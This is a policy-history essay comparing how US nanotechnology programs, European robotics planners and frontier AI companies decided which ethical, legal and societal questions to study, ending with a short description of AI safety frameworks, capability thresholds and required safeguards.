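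The Initiative promised from the start to study ethical, legal and societal implications, following the genome project's example. According to *Too Little, Too Late?* (Bennett and Sarewitz, 2005), scholars of science and society had shown almost no interest in nanotechnology before federal grants began in about 2001. These grants created the field, so there was little earlier work to compare with the funder's categories.

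The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, spent about $10 million on societal research in the Initiative's first four years. That was 1.3 percent of the agency's own nanotechnology spending and less than 0.4 percent of the $2.7 billion that all federal agencies spent, compared with 5 percent for the genome project.

### The 2003 Act

Congress gave the program a legal basis in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President George W. Bush signed on December 3, 2003. The act authorized $3.7 billion for fiscal years 2005 to 2008 and listed eleven activities. Seven concern research, three concern American competitiveness, and one concerns society.

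Fisher and Mahajan (2006), in *Contradictory intent?*, argue that the Act requires two conflicting approaches. Activity 7 calls for "accelerating the deployment and application" of nanotechnology research by private companies. Activity 10 calls for ensuring that ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns are "considered during the development of nanotechnology". Reflection might show that a product should be changed or delayed, but a race to market leaves little time for either.

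Activity 10 lists four measures, which Fisher and Mahajan rank from weakest to strongest:

- The program must fund research on societal concerns and spread the results.
- Its interdisciplinary research centers must include activities that address these concerns.
- "Insofar as possible", it must integrate research on these concerns with the technical research.
- It must bring in the public through regular discussions, such as citizens' panels.

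A center could meet the requirement for "activities" by hiring an ethicist, even if no engineer ever consulted that person. Integrating the research goes further, because a finding about privacy could then change a sensor's design while engineers were still working on it. Fisher and Mahajan knew of no earlier federal technology program that had done this. But the Act did not specify who should consider these questions or whether their conclusions would be binding.

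Calling activities 7 and 10 "contradictory" overstates the conflict. Some officials expected reflection to speed up sales. They had seen the public resist genetically modified crops and wanted to avoid a repeat. Philip Bond, a senior Commerce Department official, said six days after the signing that the government should address legitimate ethical issues early "as a business proposition". On this view, the two activities conflict only when reflection gives reasons to slow down or stop, and the Act has no rule for that case.

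Funding decisions offer a clue to what Congress expected. The House Science Committee defeated an amendment that would have reserved at least 5 percent of the program's funds for research on societal and ethical implications. That share would have come to $185 million over four years if Congress had spent everything it authorized. In 2004 the NSF instead opened a competition for a Center for Nanotechnology in Society, worth about $2.6 million a year for five years. The NSF also funded other societal research, but the gap between the two amounts is large.

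Bargaining also had a large influence on the list of societal concerns. Bennett and Sarewitz spoke to the staff who drafted the bill. Science bills usually pass by unanimous consent, so a single member's objection can block one. One Democratic representative obtained the clause on citizens' panels in exchange for her support. The Act's mention of "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" reflected the worries of a single representative. Senate staff wanted one large center partly because they thought the University of South Carolina, in the home state of the committee's senior Democrat, could win it.

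Another change of wording may have removed a question. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products atom by atom and copy themselves. If the copying never stopped, the machines could in theory consume the planet, a scenario known as "grey goo". The House bill called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the final Act called for one on "molecular self-assembly", which chemists already knew to be possible. Arie Rip and Marloes van Amerom recount the change in a chapter of *Governing Future Technologies* (Kaiser, Kurath and colleagues, 2010). The clause still mentioned manufacturing, so a study could have covered Drexler's idea, though a spokesman for the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, doubted that it would.

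There were scientific grounds for leaving out the idea of self-copying machines. The Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that such a machine's fingers would be too fat to pick up single atoms and too sticky to let them go. Bennett and Sarewitz suspect, though they call it speculation, that scientists had another reason to declare the machines impossible. If machines could copy themselves out of control, it would be sensible to give up some lines of research, and they think scientists found that unthinkable.

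### A category for leftovers

Activity 10 listed environmental concerns alongside ethical and legal ones, but the Initiative separated them. Its core documents split responsible development into environmental, health and safety (EHS) research, education and outreach, and "other" issues, according to Sandler (2009), in *Nanotechnology*. EHS researchers measured how toxic the new materials were and how they moved through the environment. Education and outreach meant preparing a workforce, teaching the public about nanotechnology and encouraging people to accept it. Sandler, a philosopher, considers the support for both substantial compared with support for the "other" issues, although independent reviews had found even the EHS effort too weak and poorly organized.

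The other issues typically got a few sentences at the end of a section. In its 2005 review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a panel of presidential advisers introduced these issues with the word "Finally". The panel recommended dialogue with stakeholders, but did not say who they were, what the issues were or what the dialogue should achieve. The Initiative's 2008 web page, *Societal Dimensions*, grouped ethics research with outreach and education, and gave most of its space to exhibits, teaching materials and webinars.

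Sandler sorted the leftovers into five types:

| Type of issue | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social context | Unfair or weak institutions already in place | Unequal exposure to environmental hazards |
| Contested moral | Practices that many citizens want to prohibit | Building artificial organisms |
| Technoculture | A society's habits in using technology | Relying on a technical fix and ignoring the cause |
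| Form of life | Changes to conditions that customs depend on | Longer lives that alter family duties and Medicare |
| Transformational | Changes to what people are, or to their place in nature | Self-aware artificial intelligence |

The usual reason for postponing these issues was that few products existed yet, so it was too soon to know what the ethical problems would be. Sandler replied that toxicologists also had to make predictions from earlier technologies, the general features of nanotechnology and the settings in which people would use it. If this was enough to start research on toxicity, Sandler argued, it was also enough to start research on these other issues.

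His reply works best for issues of social context, because they depend on facts about society that researchers can already observe. In *Tiny Technology, Enormous Implications*, a 2007 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he and the political scientist Christopher Bosso used the example of where companies put hazardous plants. Poor communities and those with many minority residents already lived with more than their share of environmental hazards. Many of the new nanotechnology factories would probably carry environmental risks too, and the same zoning rules and political inequalities would help decide who lived next to them. This connected the issue to nanotechnology, although one could conclude otherwise because nanotechnology had not caused the existing inequality. The reply is less convincing for self-aware machines, because nobody in 2009 could have observed very much about them.

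### What the usual list had in common

The communication scholar Bruce Lewenstein objected to the categories themselves. In *What Counts as a ‘Social and Ethical Issue’ in Nanotechnology?* (Lewenstein, 2005), he went through the topics that reports usually listed, including the environment, the workforce, privacy, patents, international politics and human enhancement. They raised similar questions, such as whether a factory's investors, workers or neighbors would bear its risks, which students would get the new training, and who would control personal data once tiny cameras were cheap. He concluded that all the topics involved fairness, equity, justice and especially power, which was not itself a listed topic.

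Official reports also kept "social and ethical" issues apart from economics, national security and the workplace. Lewenstein thought this separation hid differences in power. When a government sets a safe exposure level for factory workers, employers and workers bargain over it, rarely as equals. If people treat the subject only as technical safety, they will discuss measurements and national competitiveness and may not notice the bargaining. At one national network of nanotechnology laboratories, the branch that organized a workshop on safety was separate from the branch for social and ethical issues.

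Lewenstein called any attempt to draw the boundary in advance an exercise of power. In a weak sense, that is true of every classification, including his own. His principle is also too broad for an official deciding how to spend $10 million, because it covers nearly everything. As he acknowledged, almost all of his argument would apply equally to biotechnology or information science.

Even so, his argument points to a practical flaw. Fairness and power matter in all the other topics, so a separate heading for them would probably have produced one more small office. Considering them within each category would do more good. For example, researchers studying whether a particle damages lungs could also examine who will breathe it.

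Some ethicists may have shared the official way of thinking. *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics* (Ferrari, 2010) describes how many authors treat ethical issues as a matter of risks and benefits. Someone who thinks this way can study fairness, but will tend to treat unfairness as one more risk to weigh.

### How particle safety became the agenda

Rip and van Amerom describe the priority given to toxicity as a "de facto agenda", which no single authority set. Such an agenda emerges as many organizations react to each other, and it becomes hard to change. The two researchers reconstructed this agenda's history from documents, newsletters, blogs and their own experience in the field, and admit to relying partly on gossip.

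In 2002 the possible dangers of nanoparticles attracted little interest. Munich Re, which sells insurance to other insurers, published a general warning in January, to almost no response. In March, scientists at Rice University told the US Environmental Protection Agency that engineered nanomaterials might build up in the human body. In July the ETC Group, a Canadian activist organization, proposed that companies stop making these materials until more was known. It repeated the proposal in January 2003, and the field's promoters reacted with denial and anger.

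Nanotechnology then drew attention from people its promoters could not easily ignore. In April 2003 the British press reported that Prince Charles was worried about it, and in June the British government commissioned a study from two national academies, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Although Greenpeace published a fairly moderate report in July, the NanoBusiness Alliance's spokesman called it "industrial terrorism". Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the US House Science Committee, said there would always be people "on the extreme".

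Early toxicity results followed in 2004. In May that year another reinsurer, Swiss Re, compared the risks of carbon nanotubes to those of asbestos, and this time the warning got worldwide attention. Rip and van Amerom treat this warning as the turning point. In July the two academies advised caution about releasing nanoparticles into the environment. In October, Rice University set up an international council to assess and reduce the risks, with L'Oréal, DuPont, Procter & Gamble and Unilever among the founding sponsors. The NanoBusiness Alliance had representatives on the council, fifteen months after the remark about terrorism. Boehlert later called for more money for risk research.

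Rip and van Amerom argue that Swiss Re's report would have had no such effect two years earlier, and they cite Munich Re's report as evidence. The comparison is suggestive, but the reports also differed in content. Munich Re wrote in general terms, whereas Swiss Re named a material that had already cost insurers a great deal of money.

By 2006, in their account, the focus on particle safety could no longer be reversed. Government agencies were drafting rules or asking companies to report voluntarily, companies were considering codes of conduct, and international working groups were meeting. The people involved now had jobs and procedures that concerned particle safety, so anyone who wanted to discuss something else had to persuade them to change course. Critics did object that the focus on safety left out what the materials were for.

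Activists had also changed what they talked about. The ETC Group listed grey goo as a possible concern in 2003, but in July 2004 it denied ever having raised the idea, and Prince Charles distanced himself from it that same month. Rip and van Amerom interpret this as tactical. Once particle safety was a respectable concern, critics who mentioned grey goo risked being ignored on everything else. An agenda can therefore constrain what its critics say as well as what its sponsors say, and in this case it may have made the critics more accurate.

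### The Dutch program

The Netherlands offers a test of whether more money would have helped. According to the Rathenau Instituut's *Nano in the Netherlands* (2018), the Dutch parliament considered nanotechnology in the summer of 2009 and adopted three motions, which called for reference values for workers' exposure to common nanoparticles, a mandatory public risk analysis, and a duty to report nanoparticles in products. All three motions concerned particles, so the politicians had much the same priority as the industry even though they had no products to sell.

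NanoNextNL was a public-private program that ran from 2010 to 2016, with more than 100 companies, universities and research institutes and a total budget of €250 million. Parliament asked that 15 percent go to research on risk and impact, which would have been €37.5 million. Van Wezel, van Lente and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Analysis and Technology Assessment in Support of Technology Development*, describe what the consortium did in response. It created one theme for risk analysis and technology assessment, alongside nine technical themes. (Technology assessment studies a technology's possible effects on society, often with public participation.)

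The 15 percent included toxicology, so it is not directly comparable to the American 0.4 percent. Within the theme, one program studied risks to human health, another studied risks to the environment, and the third covered everything else, including ethics, fairness, public opinion and regulation. The division between measurable risks and other questions remained despite the much larger budget.

Parliament's request concerned a share of the money, and the questions seem to have come mostly from inside the consortium. Its specialists helped doctoral students choose topics and wrote a checklist for people with a product idea. Ten of the questions are about risk, such as whether the product is less risky than existing ones and whether material could escape during production, use or disposal. Another six are about society. They include how the technology would change relationships between the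 people it affects, which is close to Lewenstein's concern with power, and what society would miss if the idea never reached the market. Van Wezel and colleagues recommend combining the list with ordinary business planning to make the business more likely to succeed. An innovator could answer all sixteen questions without considering whether the people affected should have a say in the decision.

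The program did reach technical researchers. Eighty-three people took a two-day course, and 56 of the 225 doctoral students had to include a section on risk or technology assessment in their theses. Many wrote only a short reflection, and 10 had used the coaching on offer. One student studied how well membranes remove carbon nanoparticles from water. Another used technology assessment to find applications for a sensor, which is useful but resembles market research.

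One to three years after the course, 78 percent of questionnaire respondents said they knew what risk analysis and technology assessment involved and how to use them in their research. The figure comes from people who worked in the program and received its funding, and they do not report how many participants responded. It also measures what researchers said they knew rather than what they did differently.

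The team's own advice for next time is to bring risk and technology assessment into the writing of research proposals. At NanoNextNL, much of this work began after the technical projects had been chosen, so a student could study a project's risks or suggest uses for it but had little chance of choosing a different project. The work's future was also uncertain. In its plans for after the program, NanoNextNL (2016) was still looking to the health ministry and European sources to help pay for risk and technology assessment facilities.

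### The case for putting toxicity first

There were strong reasons to address toxicity first. Workers were already handling the materials, and asbestos had shown how much harm a delay could do. Risk analysts also had an established method. They test a substance on cells or animals to find the level at which it does harm, estimate how much of it people will take in, and compare the two, with a margin for uncertainty. If exposure is too high, a regulator can limit it, and the manufacturer can seal the process or change the particle.

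Chemical law also gave officials a way to use findings about risk. Van Wezel and colleagues point out that many chemical regulations include risk analysis, but none requires technology assessment. If researchers find that a particle is toxic, they can report it to an official with the power to act. Nobody had a comparable duty to act on a finding that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. A funder who wants results will reasonably prefer research that somebody can act on.

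The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann gave another reason for caution about the wider agenda. In *If and Then*, a 2007 essay, he criticized ethicists who begin by asking what would follow if some remote technology became possible and soon write as though it were on its way. He regarded ethical attention as scarce. A committee that debates whether people should live forever, for example, has less time to consider the dust in a factory. In a later chapter, *Philosophy of technoscience in the regime of vigilance* (2010), Nordmann noted that evaluating nanotechnology's promise and peril had been an aim of the field from the beginning, and that this had produced what he called, following Rip, a "division of moral labor".

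Nordmann's warning counts against much of the grey goo debate, but it is harder to apply in advance. Artificial intelligence that exceeds human capacity was probably the most far-fetched item in the 2003 Act, yet two decades later it was a mainstream policy concern. The Initiative also neglected some problems to which the warning does not apply. The unequal placement of hazardous plants, for example, already existed, and by Nordmann's standard it deserved attention before immortality did.

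Researchers had also measured the unequal distribution of factories by counting hazards and comparing neighborhoods, so a lack of data cannot explain why the subject ended up among the "other" issues. The kind of remedy each problem needed may explain it better. A company can respond to a toxicity result by redesigning a particle and then carry on, but a fairer distribution of factories would require changes to zoning and local political power, which a nanotechnology program did not control.

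Separating measurable risks from other social questions led to progress on a danger that promoters were still denying in 2003. It gave competitors, regulators and some of their critics a problem small enough to study together. But it did not settle even that problem, and more than twenty years after the first warnings, Surber (2025), in *Too Enabling to Fail*, was still tracing tensions between the safety of nanomaterials and the drive to innovate.

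The drawback of this division is clearest in the response to two complaints from the ETC Group. In the years around the Initiative's launch, the group asked whether nanotechnology was safe and who would gain from it economically. By the end of 2004, large companies were helping to pay for work on safety, while the question of who would gain stayed mostly with activists and a few scholars. The same group had raised both questions, so a failure to raise the second cannot explain the difference. Safety may simply have been more urgent, but companies could also address it without giving up any of the gains.

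## European robotics: ethical questions as obstacles on a roadmap

American nanotechnology officials put most questions of fairness and power in a catch-all category. The European robotics industry instead listed ethical questions in its plans among the things that might keep robots off the market. It then coordinated a project to test whether each question was really about robots.

For decades, industrial robots had worked behind barriers in factories, repeating the same movements. In the 2000s manufacturers hoped to sell machines for homes, hospitals and streets, which would move among people, learn, and make some decisions without supervision. One was a care robot to help elderly patients stay at home. A patient might ask who could watch the robot's recordings, or whether a machine was a decent substitute for a nurse, while the manufacturer might ask who would have to pay if the robot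 hurt someone.

### From EUROP to SPARC

In October 2005 manufacturers and research institutes formed the European Robotics Technology Platform (EUROP) with support from the European Commission. The founders included the robot makers KUKA and ABB and the electronics company Philips, according to Rommetveit, Gunnarsdóttir and colleagues in *Mind the gaps! EU and the makings of robot autonomy*.

The Commission also paid for much of the platform's planning. Between 2006 and 2009 it funded the project that produced the industry's research agenda, EUROP's *Robotic Visions to 2020 and Beyond* (2009). KUKA managed the project, and its chief executive, Horst Kayser, presented the agenda in Brussels as EUROP's president (KUKA, 2009). About 130 institutions took part. The published list of contributors includes companies, universities, research institutes, space agencies and the Commission itself,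 but no trade unions, patients' groups or care workers' organizations.

In January 2010 the industry network and its academic counterpart began euRobotics, a joint three-year project funded by the Commission and coordinated by KUKA. Its organizers, Bischoff, Guhl and colleagues, wrote in their paper *euRobotics* that industry would be the driver because it had the greatest need for innovation and a strong market position. They put the Commission's spending on robotics research at about €400 million between 2007 and 2010. The project did not control that money, but its tasks included keeping the research agenda up to date and getting others to follow it.

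The industry gained more direct influence over public money in June 2014, when the Commission and an association also called euRobotics launched SPARC, a public-private partnership. The European Commission's *EU launches world's largest civilian robotics programme* (2014) promised €700 million and predicted 240,000 new jobs. euRobotics' *€2.8 billion to strengthen EU lead in robotics* (2014) also counted the €2.1 billion that European industry was expected to invest.

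The association suggested research topics, priorities and a division of the funding. The Commission made the final decisions and invited proposals from researchers. euRobotics' *Strategic Research Agenda for Robotics in Europe 2014-2020* (2014) was one of the source documents for those invitations. The association described itself as "led by industry", although companies and researchers were equally represented in its executive. Other interested parties could join as associate members.

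The Commission largely shared the industry's aims. One of its officials told the 2010 annual meeting that the funding was meant to give European robotics companies new technology and make them more competitive. At a later workshop, some academic roboticists complained that they now had to "follow the money", meaning the Commission's priorities.

### How a question became an obstacle

Rommetveit's team gave the most detailed account of how this network treated ethics. Their finished study draws on more than 300 documents, most of them public, as well as seven interviews and a two-day workshop in Utrecht in February 2014. The documents are good evidence of how the industry officially described ethical questions. The interviews and workshop are weaker evidence of what people in the field thought, because few people took part and the workshop report mostly paraphrases them.

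The team also had its own interests. It belonged to an EU-funded project on technology assessment. Its policy recommendations, which Rommetveit, Strand and colleagues set out in *Making autonomy in robotics and law*, gave technology assessors "decisive roles" in connecting roboticists with the public.

To draw up the roadmap, EUROP's planners imagined products, such as a robot assistant for disabled people, and asked what each would have to do and which technologies were missing. They also looked at current research to see what new products it might allow. The later euRobotics project identified 66 gaps in technology and knowledge.

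The 2009 agenda treated ethical, legal and societal issues as another kind of gap. The last of its eight recommendations was to "avoid ethical, legal, and societal issues becoming barriers". According to the agenda, early awareness of these issues would allow timely legislation and public discussion, and so help new markets develop.

Two pages of EUROP's agenda cover privacy, job losses, people who might not benefit from robots, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. EUROP warns that companion robots could collect personal information about their users and bystanders. It also recommends that robots should support human carers without replacing them, and should not imitate human form or behavior.

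Treating such a concern as an obstacle fixes in advance what counts as resolving it, namely that the robot can be sold. If patients object to being filmed, the manufacturer can remove the camera, seek a law that allows filming, or persuade patients that filming is harmless. These options would leave patients in very different positions, but any of them would allow the robot to be sold. If patients decided that they did not want the robot at all, this would be a failure under the roadmap, even if the patients were right.

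In their plans for euRobotics, Bischoff and colleagues placed the work on ethics under the commercial use of research, between tasks on entrepreneurship and market studies. The project would ask robotics companies which issues were "preventing or hindering the development of markets". It would then bring companies and regulators together to discuss how to remove these barriers, and compare how long this would take with how long the market could wait. The organizers had a reasonable concern about small companies, which often discovered legal problems late and had little influence over regulators.

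In Utrecht, an industry representative cited competition from Korea and Japan as a reason to investigate the issues hindering European robots. Rommetveit's team describes a resulting division of labor in which scientists bridge the technical gaps while scholars of ethics, law and society clear obstacles from the road.

Company leadership does not fully explain this attitude. Robot Companions for Citizens, a consortium of 73 academic institutions, left relatively little room for industry in its unsuccessful bid for a very large EU research grant. Its academics, like the companies, were committed to building robots, and the consortium at first paid little attention to ethical, legal and societal issues. It added experts on them later.

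Both groups presented Europe's aging population as a reason to develop robots. Some workshop participants doubted this. One roboticist called the European program for aging societies "a disaster based in erroneous ideas" about what robots could do. Others from both robotics and ethics thought the plan to use autonomous robots in care was poorly considered. The roadmap included tasks for making care robots acceptable, but no obvious task for finding out whether the money would do more good if it paid for human carers.

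### The word-replacement test

In 2012 Christophe Leroux and Roberto Labruto wrote an assessment of ethical, legal and societal issues for euRobotics. To keep the work manageable, they considered only issues specific to autonomous robots. They wrote that they would "always try to guess if ELS issues disappear or not" when "device" replaced "robot" and "technology" replaced "robotics". (ELS stands for ethical, legal and societal.)

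The test has four steps:

1. Describe the issue in a sentence about a robot.
2. Replace "robot" with "device".
3. Ask whether the sentence still describes a problem.
4. If it does, drop the issue, because it concerns technology in general. If the problem has disappeared, keep the issue, because it is specific to robots.

The care robot shows how this works. The sentences below are invented, but the results for each type of issue match those in the assessment.

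| Issue | Sentence about a robot | After the replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A robot records a patient at home | A camera or baby monitor can do the same | Dropped |
| Dignity | A robot handles a patient like an object | A mechanical hoist can do the same | Dropped |
| Equality | Only rich patients can afford the robot | Many medical devices are expensive | Dropped |
| Liability | A robot injures a patient by doing something it learned after it was sold | An ordinary device does not learn | Kept |

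Leroux and Labruto considered several kinds of robots, including assistive robots, security robots, toys and exoskeletons (wearable powered frames). For each kind, they excluded privacy, equality and dignity because an existing technology raised a similar problem. They kept liability for learned behavior because the law had treated robots as objects that did what their makers designed them to do.

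The test measures how new a problem is, not how serious it is. A care robot might record every patient every day, while injuries from learned behavior might be rare, yet the test excludes the first problem and keeps the second. It can also let through new problems that are fairly harmless. The legal proposal that followed has a chapter on intellectual property that covers whether a robot could be the author of its own works, although the test had already excluded patient privacy.

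Some of the problems that dropped out were also more immediate. In *Making robotic autonomy through science, ethics and law*, Rommetveit, Gunnarsdóttir and colleagues report what roboticists told the Utrecht workshop about their daily work. One treated children recovering from brain injuries, and his robots needed data about each child in order to adapt to that child. Another worked with autistic children and said that his robot only appeared autonomous, because a researcher stayed "hidden in the closet" during the sessions. Therapists therefore already had reason to think about patients' data, while robots that acted independently were still mostly in the future. Nordmann had warned of this kind of speculative ethics in nanotechnology.

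The result also depends heavily on how the robot is described. Suppose it follows the patient from room to room, starts conversations and becomes something like a friend. An ordinary device does none of this, and the patient may tell the robot things he would never say in front of a camera. EUROP had singled out companion robots as a privacy concern because they could become so involved in people's social lives. A fuller description might therefore have kept privacy on the list.

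A broader replacement word would have had the opposite effect. Bajart, a Commission official responsible for robotics research, listed questions about privacy, jobs and responsibility in her slides *Ethical and Societal issues in robotics*, and noted that they were valid for any autonomous or automated system, "not only robots". If "autonomous system" replaces "robot", liability for learned behavior is no longer specific to robots either, since a program that trades shares can also learn to do something its makers did not intend.

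"Robot" may be the wrong category to regulate. Robohub's position paper *The legal issues of robotics* points out that the word covers machines with very little in common, and argues that different classes of device need different rules. A surgical robot and a driverless car may both learn, but a lawyer who wants to protect patients will probably find medical device law more useful than car law.

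### When general law is enough

There are good reasons for the test. Data protection law applies to a recording whichever machine made it, and separate privacy rules for robots, cameras and phones would probably contradict one another. In 2008, *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe* found only a few ethical regulations that dealt explicitly with robots, but a "vast number" that might apply to them. A small robotics project can reasonably leave subjects such as privacy to others and study the cases that existing rules do not cover.

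Dropping an issue from the project works only if somebody else takes it up. If roboticists leave privacy to data protection officials, and those officials leave robots to roboticists, both decisions may be sensible, but nobody examines the recordings a robot makes in a patient's bedroom. The test has no step for passing an issue on, and according to Rommetveit's team, the dropped issues disappeared from the rest of the analysis.

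Others largely dealt with privacy. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, and national authorities can enforce it against robot makers as they can against anyone else. Dignity in care is a harder case. The EU's Charter protects human dignity, but each country runs its own care system, and no authority checks for dignity across Europe the way data protection authorities check for privacy.

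Other researchers had already studied the ethics of robots. A group of roboticists and scholars wrote a roadmap for "roboethics" in 2006, and the EU project Ethicbots published its results in 2009. Both started from people's needs and rights. Their work supports the defense, because it shows that others were studying the neglected questions. However, according to Rommetveit's team, the euRobotics legal proposal sidestepped both projects and so drew little on their findings.

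### Electronic persons

The European Commission uses green papers to open public discussion of possible legislation. In 2012 euRobotics published a "suggestion" for a green paper on robots, noting that it was not official. Rommetveit and colleagues point out in *Mind the gaps!* that EU-funded research projects do not normally propose EU laws, and that an industry platform coordinated this project.

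They also describe the two main authors as industry representatives. This is only partly accurate, because one came from the aerospace company Alenia Aermacchi but the other came from CEA List, part of a French public research organization. Academic lawyers also contributed. The AI and Robot Law Research Centre at the University of Würzburg records in *Suggestion for a green paper on the legal framework for robotics* (2013) that it helped develop the proposals.

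The proposal treated liability as the main obstacle, because companies would hesitate to invest while nobody knew who would pay for the damage a robot did. It offered a series of comparisons for increasingly capable machines. Suppose a care company supplies a robot that injures a patient:

- If the robot did what its maker had designed it to do, it is an object, and the analysis starts with the maker's responsibility.
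- If it can move about freely, it resembles an animal, and its keeper, the care company, is liable.
- If it can learn and make decisions, it resembles a child, and the care company is liable if it supervised the robot badly.
- If the law made it an "electronic person", the robot itself could be liable.

The comparisons with an animal and a child come from a draft European civil code. As the machine becomes more capable, attention moves from the company that built it to the people who keep it. Under the third comparison, a care company that had supervised the robot properly might owe the patient nothing. Rommetveit's team sees this as a way to shift liability away from producers. The proposal does tend to do this, but that does not prove intent, and an injured patient might still have had a claim against the manufacturer under product liability law.

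The proposal to create an "electronic person" came with the argument that a strict separation between "man and machine" was no longer acceptable in law. It did not depend on robots having feelings. A company is already a legal person, which can own money, sign contracts and be sued. Robohub treats personhood for robots as a similar tool, to be judged by whether it is useful. For example, an electronic person might have an insurance fund that could compensate an injured patient without requiring the patient to prove which of several companies had made the mistake.

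This solution is weak because a robot has no money of its own. Some person or company would have to pay into the fund, and the law could make that person or company liable instead. Personhood would then do little except let the others involved limit what they owed.

### RoboLaw and the European Parliament

Legal scholars in a second EU-funded project, RoboLaw, started instead from fundamental rights and existing laws, and asked how the same robots would affect them. In *Regulating Robotics*, a paper requested by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini and Palmerini (2014) argued that the effect of each application on society and fundamental rights should guide the choice of rules.

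A lawyer who took this approach to the care robot would first ask whether its recordings intrude on the patient's private life, and whether the patient can refuse them without losing care. The lawyer would ask this even though a baby monitor raises similar questions. The lawyer would also ask about liability, because a patient injured by a robot has a right to compensation, but this would be one question among several.

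RoboLaw aimed to help society get the full benefit of robots. Its *Final Report Summary*, in CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, calls for "legislation promoting innovation" in healthcare and proposes special liability rules for surgical robots, prostheses and care robots. The project also depended on developers for information. At its launch, one speaker proposed that the researchers who built robots describe them in a catalog for lawyers and philosophers to study. Developers know their machines best, but such a catalog lets them decide which features the lawyers see.

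RoboLaw's researchers presented their findings to the legal affairs committee, which set up a working group on robotics in 2015. In February 2017 the full Parliament adopted a resolution asking the Commission to propose civil law rules on robotics. The resolution, which was not itself a law, asked the Commission to consider options including compulsory insurance and, for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, the status of "electronic persons". Under paragraph 59(f), quoted by the RENFORCE Blog (2018), that status would possibly apply where robots "make autonomous decisions or otherwise interact with third parties independently".

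The idea from the euRobotics proposal had therefore reached Parliament, but so had the concerns that the word-replacement test had removed. The committee's report called for special emphasis on "human safety, privacy, integrity, dignity and autonomy". Parliament also wanted ethical codes for engineers and research review committees, standard licenses for people who design or use robots, and a new body to advise on ethical problems.

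RoboLaw probably helped bring these concerns back. It had a direct channel to the committee, whose emphasis on rights closely resembles RoboLaw's. But Parliament must respect the Charter anyway, and its members might have raised privacy and dignity without RoboLaw. They also accepted part of the industry's framing. The committee warned in its report that differences between national laws would create "obstacles for an effective development of robotics", and gave this as a reason for European legislation.

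In Bachrach and Baratz's terms, the test had kept privacy and dignity off one agenda. It took about five years for a public body with its own sources of advice to add them to another. That might not have happened if the legal affairs committee had heard only from euRobotics.

### What became of electronic personhood

Lawyers objected to electronic personhood before Parliament voted. *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for the legal affairs committee, has a section on the "incongruity" of making robots liable legal persons. Its author, the French law lecturer Nathalie Nevejans, wrote an open letter in 2018 asking the Commission not to create such a status. According to the text in UP Magazine, the letter argued that the case for personhood rested on an "erroneous assertion" that nobody could prove liability for the damage a robot caused.

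The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, also rejected the idea, at least for the next 10 to 15 years. It argued that European law on transport and insurance already contained the necessary principles. The law on car accidents, for example, can separate the question of whether a victim is covered by insurance from that of who was at fault. In the same way, an insurer could pay a patient injured by a robot and then argue with the manufacturer about what had gone wrong.

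If the Bar Council was right, liability was less specific to robots than it had seemed in 2012. Because of cars, lawyers had long dealt with dangerous machines, many victims and complicated questions of fault. Someone who applied the word-replacement test with "car" instead of "device" might have dropped liability along with privacy.

The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in October 2020 Parliament itself resolved that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU dealt with much of the problem by revising its ordinary law on defective products. The revised directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers software and includes a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold among the factors for deciding whether it was defective. An injured patient would again seek compensation first from the manufacturer, who had received less attention when robots were compared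 with animals and children.

The 2012 test therefore identified a real gap in the law, since legislators eventually had to change the rules to cover machines that learn. But it was a poor guide to the remedy, because a problem that passed the test as unlike those of other technology turned out to fit within general product law.

### After the obstacle framing

EuRobotics itself came to treat ethics more broadly. In 2016 Leroux and the philosopher Vincent Müller organized a session of its group on ethical, legal and social issues. The program in euRobotics' *Workshops ERF 2016* still included a discussion of actions "to overcome difficulties". By 2019 Müller chaired the group, and the description of its work on its euRobotics page begins with public concern that robots threaten jobs, privacy, quality of life and peace. None of these concerns is specific to robots, so the word-replacement test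 would probably have removed them all.

The group also contributed to a 2019 agenda for a broader European partnership on AI. In 2021 the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership succeeded SPARC, and robotics became one part of a larger program. Ethics had meanwhile moved closer to the center of European policy. In 2012 euRobotics would study an ethical issue only if it could be shown to belong to robotics. De Pagter (2023) describes how ethical ideas now help the EU define which problems its robotics and AI policies should address.

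A trace of the older approach remains in Robotics4EU, an EU-funded project that consulted citizens and began designing a model for assessing robots. According to CORDIS, the model would help estimate how far a robot is "ready to be accepted by society at large", considering ethical values and economic, legal and social needs. A care robot that recorded patients without their consent should get a poor score, even if a camera could do the same. But if patients understood the robot and still preferred a nurse, a readiness scale would count their preference as a sign that the robot needed more work.

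## Frontier AI: company lists of harms and the thresholds that trigger action

The largest AI companies say in advance which findings would make them stop, for a short list of dangers. Nanotechnology and robotics planners chose which ethical questions to study but rarely did this. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually publish a frontier safety framework, in which they name the dangerous abilities they test for and state what they will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

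### From a category to a safeguard

Most frameworks work in four steps:

1. The company picks a tracked category, such as cyberattack.
2. It runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. For example, testers might ask the model to break into a copy of a protected network.
3. It compares the results with a threshold, a description of an ability that the company considers too dangerous without extra protection.
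4. If the model has reached the threshold, the company must apply a required safeguard, such as closer monitoring, tighter security or a delay.

OpenAI has two thresholds for cyberattack, High and Critical. A model at the Critical level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached this level. It paused about two weeks of training and made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds roughly 20 percent to computing costs. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold and needed stronger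 safeguards.

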